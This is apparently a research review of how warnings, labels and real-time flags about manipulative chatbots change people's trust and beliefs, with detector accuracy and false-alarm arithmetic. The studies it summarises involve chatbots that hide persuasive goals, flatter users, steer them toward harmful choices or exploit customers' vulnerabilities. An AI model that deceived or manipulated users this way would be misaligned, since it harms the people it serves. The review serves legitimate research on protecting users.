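The implied-truth effect, in which warnings on some false items make the rest seem more credible, can also be rational. Suppose 100 of 200 headlines are true, and fact-checkers flag 30 of the 100 false ones. Of the 170 unflagged headlines, 100 are true, so a reader should now be 59% sure of each instead of 50%. The 70 false headlines the fact-checkers missed gain as much credibility as the true ones.

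Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, developed a Bayesian model of this inference. In the model, a reader starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often they make mistakes. Whatever these beliefs are, the reader should believe the headline less if it has a warning and more if it does not.

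As with distrust, people can take this too far. A reader who thinks fact-checkers caught 80 of the 100 false headlines, when they caught only 30, would be 83% sure that each unflagged headline is true, instead of 59%.

In Study 1, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through MTurk in 2017 and showed each 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The control group saw no tags. The table shows how often participants rated the headlines as accurate.

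| Headlines | Control group | Group that saw tags |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a tag | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| False, without a tag | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| True, without a tag | 53.0% | 54.2% |

Both effects were small but statistically significant. On the full rating scale, untagged headlines gained about a third as much credibility as tagged ones lost. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

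Pennycook and colleagues estimate that tags would raise average belief in false news if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of false headlines. The ratings from Study 1 imply a threshold closer to a quarter. Fact-checkers may well tag a smaller share than that, since inventing a story takes much less time than checking one.

But this calculation leaves out the true headlines, which gained about as much credibility as the untagged false ones. If most of what people read is true, most of the extra belief will go to true stories. The implied-truth effect may then do some good overall, unless the false stories that gain credibility are especially harmful.

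In Study 2, Pennycook and colleagues tested a remedy on 1,568 people who shared political content on social media. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. If fact-checkers label both kinds, a missing stamp should no longer suggest that a headline is true. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing unstamped headlines.

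| Headlines without a stamp | Control group | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied-truth effect. The share of participants who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%. This supports the model's explanation, although willingness to share is only a rough guide to belief.

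However, the remedy also made participants less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, including true ones. The model had predicted no difference. Readers who get used to seeing "TRUE" on verified stories may start to avoid accurate stories that nobody has checked.

The implied-truth effect does not appear in every experiment. Clayton and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found none when they tested AI labels on headlines. The effect probably depends on how thoroughly people think the items without a warning have been checked.

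Tools that flag manipulation could create the same false reassurance. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online text. One person who tried it pointed out that readers might assume the unhighlighted parts were fine. The designers suggest encouraging people to read the text before they consider the fallacies, but acknowledge that readers may then hold on to their first impressions.

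## Do warnings about persuasive AI also weaken honest AI?

Some of these warnings do weaken honest AI. Americans who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party became less willing to accept accurate corrections from it. In other experiments, warning people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them roughly halved its influence on their political views. None of these experiments tested the same warning on both an honest chatbot and a manipulative one, so it is hard to say whether a warning can reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence without also reducing an honest one's.

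### Warnings about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, 1,992 people talked about housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot argued against each participant's view on denser housing in their neighborhood. For people near the middle of the scale, the side it argued was random. It used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. Participants then answered five questions, one of which asked them to give $100 either to a charity that fights gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform.

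In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Again, the chatbot usually argued against the participant's position.

Some participants first read the general warning described earlier. In the second experiment, another group also read the specific one, which named the position the chatbot would defend. The table shows how much less the warned participants' attitudes moved than those of participants who read no warning.

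| Experiment | Warning | Change in persuasion, in points out of 100 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| 15 political questions | General | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| 15 political questions | General and specific | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. Naming the chatbot's position had no detectable additional effect, but the ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

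The 48% figure is less certain than its range suggests. In the groups without a warning, attitudes moved toward the chatbot's position by 8.4 points on average. When the researchers pooled the warnings' effect in points instead of percentages, it was 2.1 points, which is a quarter of 8.4 rather than about half. Both calculations can be correct, because attitudes moved much more on some topics than on others and the two methods weight the topics differently.

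On the other hand, the percentage may understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, this drift looks like persuasion and inflates the movement in the unwarned groups.

A British experiment found an effect of similar size with a more detailed disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies. The researchers told the chatbot in every conversation to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them, but they showed participants different notices.

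| Notice | Increase in support for the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The AI label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the group that saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. In this experiment, that disclosure alone did not protect people, but disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved its influence.

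Neither team can say whether the warned participants ended up with more accurate views. Orchinik and Rand point out that their topics typically have reasonable arguments on both sides. In the British experiment, 27 of the 60 policies leaned Conservative and 23 leaned Labour, and the disclosure appeared to weaken persuasion on all 60. Whichever side has the better case on a given issue, the disclosure probably weakened some good arguments along with the bad ones. (The statistical method pulls each policy's estimate toward the average, so the effect may vary more than this suggests.)

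Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize this problem. People who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might therefore lose influence and goodwill.

### Did people stop trusting AI in general?

Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI before and after each conversation. The warnings lowered this trust by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a 2.35-point loss to a 0.69-point gain. The researchers take this as a sign that the warnings protected people against political persuasion specifically.

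That is encouraging, but the range includes a loss of trust slightly larger than the warnings' 2.1-point effect on attitudes. The question was also about generative AI as a whole, and someone can keep trusting AI in general but still reject a true statement because of a warning about their current conversation. A stable trust rating is therefore some evidence against generalized skepticism, but little evidence either way about the tainted-truth effect. To test for that effect, researchers need a chatbot that argues for something accurate.

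### When the chatbot is telling the truth

DiGiuseppe and Robison used such a chatbot, and their strong notice about partisan bias made it 28% less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. A lighter notice left out the attack on Sam Altman's politics and mentioned only that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted toward the other party, but it still cut persuasion by 23%. The effect was not limited to strong partisans and did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. It also appeared among people who had no obvious party line to defend because their misconception went against their own party's usual position, such as Republicans who supported rent control.

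To see how people resisted, the researchers had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and pick the person who argued more and, in a separate round, the person who was more dismissive. People who read the strong notice wrote and argued more than those who read no notice, but they were not detectably more dismissive. People in the British experiment who knew the chatbot's purpose also reported more counterarguing. Both results fit Wood and Quinn's conclusion that warned people think of arguments for their own side.

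In this experiment, the people who argued more with the chatbot also kept more of their mistaken beliefs. Unlike a headline, the chatbot could answer their objections, but its answers over three rounds did not offset the effect of their suspicion. Arguing might still be good critical thinking when a chatbot is manipulative.

The distrust also extended beyond the conversation. The strong notice lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.17), though the drop may partly reflect distrust of ChatGPT itself, because the trust question named it as an example. The notice also reduced people's willingness to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. This could matter more in the long run, because people who avoid such conversations also miss later corrections.

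Persuasion fell by only about 2% with the milder notice that no AI system can be perfectly neutral, but the data are compatible with anything from a 17% decrease to a 12% increase.

### Can the results be compared?

The table puts the main results together.

| What the chatbot did | What people read first | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to shift political views in either direction | AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | −46% |
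| Promoted a policy and hid its goal | The chatbot's goal and instructions | −50% |
| Truthfully corrected misconceptions | ChatGPT's training data favors the other party | −23% |
| Truthfully corrected misconceptions | The same, plus Altman's politics | −28% |
| Truthfully corrected misconceptions | No AI is perfectly neutral | −2% (not significant) |

The warnings differed as much as the chatbots did, so we can't conclude that warnings hurt honest AI only about half as much as they hurt manipulative AI. Such a gap would mean that warned users were showing some discernment. The manipulation warning told people about a possible motive to deceive, while the partisan notice described a slant that ChatGPT might have picked up inadvertently. The partisan notice might also have cut a manipulative chatbot's influence by 28%.

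The mild notice is also hard to interpret. It did not reduce the honest chatbot's influence, but it may have been too weak to reduce any chatbot's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test it with a manipulative one.

The studies also measured different outcomes, political attitudes in one and beliefs on which most academic economists agree in the other. Both used GPT-4.1, but Orchinik and Rand also used Grok 4.5, and all their chatbots were told to persuade but not required to defend the better-supported side. Those chatbots may have made many honest arguments. The plausible ranges for the two headline results, 37% to 60% and 16% to 40%, overlap slightly.

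People may also be poor at telling the two kinds of chatbot apart without help. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety guardrails raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy more positively than the one that argued against it, and it increased their trust in AI more. A warned user who relied on such impressions could easily be more suspicious of the honest chatbot.

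If honest and manipulative chatbots are equally persuasive, a simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a warning cuts manipulative persuasion by 48% and honest persuasion by 28%. It then does more good than harm only if more than 37% of persuasive conversations are manipulative. If it cuts both by the same percentage, the threshold is 50%. If it costs honest AI only 2%, the threshold is 4%. (The calculation treats a point of movement toward the truth as equal in value to a point of movement away from it.)

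To find out which of these cases is realistic, researchers would need to give people either an honest or a manipulative chatbot on the same topic, with or without a warning. Judging by the precision of DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimates, an experiment with 2,144 people across the four groups would have only about a 50% chance of distinguishing a 48% cut from a 28% one. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 4,300 people.

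### Training tested on honest and dishonest requests

The experiment closest to this design tested a tutorial instead of a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers and picked the answer that would earn the highest reward. They also saw manipulative messages and learned how models persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

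Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, and another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and prioritized certain "Featured" ones. The researchers classed the charity and hotel chatbots as ethical and the one that named no cause as malicious.

The tutorial lowered people's odds of paying or choosing a featured hotel by 42%, a barely statistically significant result (p = 0.045). The share of people persuaded fell in all three scenarios. Fan and colleagues conclude that the tutorial made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative.

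They also report some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and only about 14 people in the video group agreed to pay the malicious chatbot. Participants also knew they would not be paying real money.

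The other sign is even harder to interpret. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the others did (6.17 compared with 5.31 on a seven-point scale). But GPT-4o, which labelled the persuasion tactics in the transcripts, found biased information more often in the hotel chatbot's messages (23.2%) than in the malicious chatbot's (9.4%). If those labels are right, the tutorial may have made people think better of a chatbot that was steering them.

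The experiment had about 46 people in each combination of training and chatbot, too few to show whether the tutorial weakened honest and dishonest requests equally. It gives no reason to think honest requests were unaffected. Refusing to donate is also not a factual error, so even a clear result would not show how the tutorial affects belief in accurate information.

### Distrust without protection

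A warning can also lower trust in a chatbot without detectably reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified.

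One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels in standard deviations.

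| Outcome | Label about flattery | Label about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

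People who read the stronger labels trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologize. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels, which lawmakers have begun to consider, may give a false sense of protection.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, nearly as much as their trust, which fell by 0.11, although only the drop in trust is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For the two stronger labels, they could do so in only one of four tests, the effect of the harm label on the intention to repair the conflict. The labels may have reduced the chatbot's influence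 a little.

Still, they did not come close to halving it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels did not change those feelings. The chatbot's position may also matter, because users have little reason to argue with a chatbot that takes their side. Chatbots in the American political experiments mostly argued against what people already thought, and the people who resisted the economic corrections did so by arguing back.

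Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how the labels would affect people's responses to an honest one. If the labels lowered trust in a chatbot that gave fair advice, people might ignore its criticism while still accepting flattery from the flattering one.

### Warnings about mistakes

Chatbots also mislead people by making mistakes, without any intention to persuade. Research on warnings about AI error has one advantage over research on persuasion, because researchers know which answers are correct and can measure responses to correct and incorrect answers separately.

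An early experiment gave an encouraging result. In January 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each person saw six genuine answers, six with minor inventions and six with major ones. In one example, a color was white in the genuine answer, a "pale violet hue" in the minor version, and neon green in the major version, which also claimed that space agencies closely guarded the truth. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

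| Answer | Average rating without a warning | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief only in the invented answers. Every answer carried the same warning, so people must have used something else to decide which ones to doubt. The questions avoided politics and obscure subjects, so participants may often have known enough to recognize an error, and one like neon green is easy to spot. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to invent these details. A current model's mistakes are likely to be less obvious, which would give warned readers fewer clues about which answers are wrong.

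Results are mixed when people have to decide whether to take a model's advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate by eye how many objects were in two photographed jars. Participants answered on their own, saw GPT-4o advice that was randomly either good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the person's situation.

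On the logic questions, this disclaimer led people to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, as a warning should. On the jars, it made people rely less on the model's estimates but no better at choosing which ones to follow. Two other methods, highlighting words with high model uncertainty and leaving out the model's final answer, mostly reduced reliance on the model overall.

Bo and colleagues judge success by a ratio, the share of good advice that people follow divided by the share of bad advice they follow. Distrust alone can raise this ratio without any gain in discernment. In the worked example at the start, it would raise the ratio from 2.0 to about 2.7. Distrust alone can't explain the disclaimer's success on the logic questions, because people followed *more* good advice there, but that result rests on only two questions.

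A small Estonian experiment found nearly the reverse. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of high school eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four correct and four wrong. Nineteen students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The table shows how often the students accepted the solutions, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

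| Text | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| AI literacy text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

Students who read the AI literacy text rejected significantly more of ChatGPT's correct solutions (p = 0.025). They also accepted somewhat fewer of its wrong solutions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On these averages, the text made students more suspicious and worse at telling good solutions from bad ones. If ChatGPT had been right nine times in ten, the share of correct decisions about whether to trust it would have fallen from 77% to 62%.

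With so few students, the evidence that discernment fell is weak. The evidence that students rejected more correct advice is stronger, though the size of the increase is very uncertain. Rejecting correct advice may also have hurt students more in the experiment than it would elsewhere. When students rejected ChatGPT's solution, Puppart and Aru removed that answer from the options, so anyone who rejected a correct solution could only get the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, a student could reject ChatGPT's answer, work through the problem and arrive at the same one.

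Students who took more time over the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of the correct solutions.

More extensive teaching may work better than the Estonian students' text, which took them about four minutes. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour AI literacy workshop improved how students used a language model on science tasks. Among the 116 students, aged 13 to 15, those who attended judged more accurately whether the model's answers were correct.

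## What happens when an assistant flags manipulation during a conversation?

Flags that appear during a conversation can remove most of a manipulative chatbot's influence, at least when every flag is correct. The experiment that showed this based its flags on the chatbot's own plans, which a real protective assistant could not read, and it did not test an honest chatbot. Evidence on the effects of wrong flags comes mainly from research on AI fact-checkers.

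### How DISARM works

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built and tested DISARM, a chat interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. The user sees an ordinary chat for the first three replies. Then a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Small tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic.

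After a short tutorial, DISARM stays mostly in the background and tags each new manipulative reply. Users can click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), an explanation of how it may be influencing them, and the hidden goal it may serve. A summary of the conversation shows what share of the replies used a tactic, lists the hidden goals, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

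An earlier version showed all of this in a permanent side panel. Most of the 12 people who tried that version ignored the panel because it held too much information, but they read the tags.

### The experiment

Smith and colleagues recruited Americans who were interested in asking an AI for advice, and analysed data from 488 of them. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in each rating. They then chose a topic to discuss from the statements they believed least and were least confident about.

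Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and secretly tried to steer them toward something harmful. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them toward risky decisions. Its 17 tactics and five kinds of hidden goal came from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier study of belief change in conversations with manipulative chatbots. Each person sent seven to ten messages. 250 people used an ordinary chat window, and the other 238 had DISARM.

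| Average result | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the chatbot's goal (0–100) | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (0–100) | +11.2 | +10.7 |
| "It had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| "It was ethical" (1–7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| "It was capable" (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| "Its advice was biased" (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plan to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

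People with DISARM moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a plausible range of 7.9 to 16.3.

The flags may have worked even better than that. Some of the remaining 3.3 points may be the usual drift of extreme answers toward the middle, since participants could choose only statements they had rated low. Some may also come from the three replies that participants read before the first flag.

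During the conversation, confidence in their views on the topic rose equally among people who received the flags and people who did not, which is some evidence that the flags did not leave people confused.

The 78% reduction is larger than the 48% that Orchinik and Rand found for warnings given before a chat, but the chatbots and topics were too different for a fair comparison. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM's notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it is unclear which of them caused the reduction, and the notice alone may account for much of it. But a notice is not always enough, since the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on a flattering chatbot had little or no effect on its influence.

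Most people who saw the flags did not actively oppose the chatbot. People with DISARM went along with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the content of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less moved further toward the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but they may already have been easier to persuade. The researchers did not analyse the messages of people without flags, so they cannot say whether the flags made anyone argue more.

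After the conversation, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden goal. People without DISARM lowered their rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.91 to 3.93, but people with DISARM rated it even lower, at 3.15. The later warning therefore did not fully replace warnings during the conversation, although the DISARM group had received both.

### Did people lose trust in AI generally?

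Participants also rated AI assistants in general, from 1 to 7, once before the conversation and again after learning about the hidden goal.

| AI assistants in general | Ordinary chat, before → after | DISARM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
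| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Trust fell in both groups. Smith and colleagues conclude that meeting a manipulative chatbot lowers trust in AI whether or not people see flags. But people in the ordinary chat had just learned that the chatbot had manipulated them, and this alone could explain their loss of trust. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed to ask the same questions before revealing the hidden goal.

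Of the four ratings, only belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell reliably further with DISARM than in the ordinary chat (0.43 points, compared with 0.06). This is a small sign that distrust of one chatbot spread to others.

### Two limits of the test

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the lower ratings of its ethics and intentions were deserved. The experiment can't show whether people would have trusted an honest chatbot flagged in the same way. If the word "manipulative" is enough to make people discount advice, false alarms could reduce an honest chatbot's influence by just as much.

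Even a correct flag could make people doubt accurate information, because a chatbot can flatter someone and tell them something true in the same reply. Smith and colleagues did not test whether people still believed the accurate statements in flagged replies.

The other limit is that the flags came from the chatbot itself. Before writing each reply, it chose at most one tactic and one hidden goal, and DISARM displayed that choice. A protective assistant monitoring another company's chatbot would have only the text of the conversation.

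Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from text alone. Two of them and a language model labelled 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two researchers agreed only moderately (0.352 to 0.486). The language model barely agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106), and the researchers abandoned it.

The disagreement between the two researchers is a problem for any detector, because if careful readers can't agree on which replies are manipulative, people will also disagree about which flags are false alarms.

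### How accurate are current detectors?

Detectors do better when the question is narrower. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied company chatbots that exploit something a customer has told them. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A chatbot instructed to promote the voucher uses the customer's money worries as a reason to take it. Two people judged whether each of 300 such replies exploited the customer's situation, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.69.

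The researchers then tested detectors on replies that all pushed the company's preferred option. Half did so exploitatively, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Language models with no special training averaged at most 62% accuracy. The best of them were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and larger models might do better. Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled replies reached 79% when they read only the reply and 83% when they also read the customer's message.

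These tests were easier than real conversations. The researchers left out replies that their two AI labellers disagreed on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The trained detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on. They missed more exploitation when customers were anxious, short of money, poorly informed or alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences use many of the same words. If so, a detector might also flag comforting replies from an honest chatbot.

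DISARM's explanations named the chatbot's hidden goal, which may be even harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues told the chatbots to conceal the company's goal, detectors trained on open sales pushes did little better than chance at telling whether a company had set a goal (area under the ROC curve between 0.53 and 0.61). Including concealed goals in the training raised the lower figure from 0.53 to 0.84.

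Scams are easier to define, because someone can check whether a landlord really controls an apartment. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had five models follow invented rental conversations one turn at a time. The table shows how often each model advised the renter to verify something, be careful or stop.

| Model | Flagged, of 240 scams | Flagged, of 60 legitimate conversations |
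|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five, was far better than the rest, so detection may be improving quickly. Llama flagged a larger share of the legitimate conversations than of the scams. It also intervened almost twice as often in scams with suspicious wording as in scams with neutral wording, which suggests it was reacting partly to style.

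Other scam detectors vary just as widely:

- *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports false alarms on 5 of 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as genuine fraud alerts from a bank.
- In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 wrongly flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages, but only 3.5% when it could retrieve reference material.
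- One model in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of 60.2%, which the researchers call unusable.

Instructions can also make a detector worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more suspicious of true claims when Guo and colleagues gave it a list of persuasion strategies to look for.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest messages. It raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about a third of its flags are correct. If 500 of the messages are manipulative, the same detector raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so nine in ten are correct.

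In general, if p is the share of messages that are manipulative, s the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × a)

The table applies this formula to the example and to two of the models Xu and colleagues tested. For those two models, it counts whole conversations instead of messages.

| Detector | Correct flags if 50% are manipulative | If 5% are | If 0.1% are |
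|---|---|---|---|
| Example (catches 90%, 10% false alarms) | 90% | 32% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on rental scams | 98% | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-4o on rental scams | 73% | 13% | 0.3% |

Even the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are uncertain, because they rest on a single false alarm in 60 legitimate conversations. Its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 5%. At 5%, only half of its flags in the middle column would be correct.

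Nobody knows how common AI manipulation is, and it surely varies by setting. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for risks of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. These risks are not the same as manipulation, and the figure excludes milder cases, but it suggests that the right-hand column may be realistic for ordinary use of a mainstream assistant.

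A company chatbot with something to sell is different. When Jiang and colleagues gave nine open-source models a sales goal, the models pursued it in 54% of their replies, compared with 14% when they had no goal. Across both sets, 9.1% of replies exploited the customer's situation. The best detectors' flags were correct about two-thirds of the time, averaged over stricter and more lenient settings.

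False alarms also add up during a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and its errors are independent, 52% of honest conversations with seven replies will contain at least one false flag. Designers can make the detector stricter about what it flags. But if 5% of messages are manipulative and the detector still catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag only about one in 190 honest messages for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

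### What a wrong flag does to belief

No experiment described here put false manipulation flags on an honest chatbot, but researchers have studied AI fact-checkers that wrongly call true headlines false. In the best-known early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's fact-check of each headline.

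ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. Its correct verdicts had no statistically significant effect on belief. Overall, the fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

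Fact-checks by people did improve it, by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines. DISARM has no flag equivalent to a "true" verdict, so it can raise belief in honest messages only indirectly, through the implied-truth effect.

AI fact-checkers have become much more accurate since then, but people still follow their mistakes. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss headlines with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. It labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and on whether the chatbot leaned left or right. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the discussion.

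| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell at least as much as trust in a false headline did after a correct verdict. Participants could question the chatbot and see its sources, but this did not protect them from its errors. True headlines started with more trust, however, so their ratings had more room to drop. The study by He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have happened without it.

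A mistaken warning may do more harm when it comes from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings attributed to AI were slightly more effective overall than warnings from other sources, such as fact-checkers.

If false alarms reduce a message's influence as much as correct flags do, and discounting an honest message is as bad as accepting a manipulative one, the example detector does more harm than good when fewer than 10% of messages are manipulative. For a detector as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on rental scams, the threshold is about 2%. Both are well below the 50% threshold for a warning that weakens honest and manipulative messages equally.

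That comparison assumes that a flag affects only the message it marks. In the DISARM experiment, the flags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot as a whole. If a false alarm lowers people's opinion of an honest chatbot in the same way, they may also discount its other replies, and the thresholds would be higher.

### When false alarms repeat

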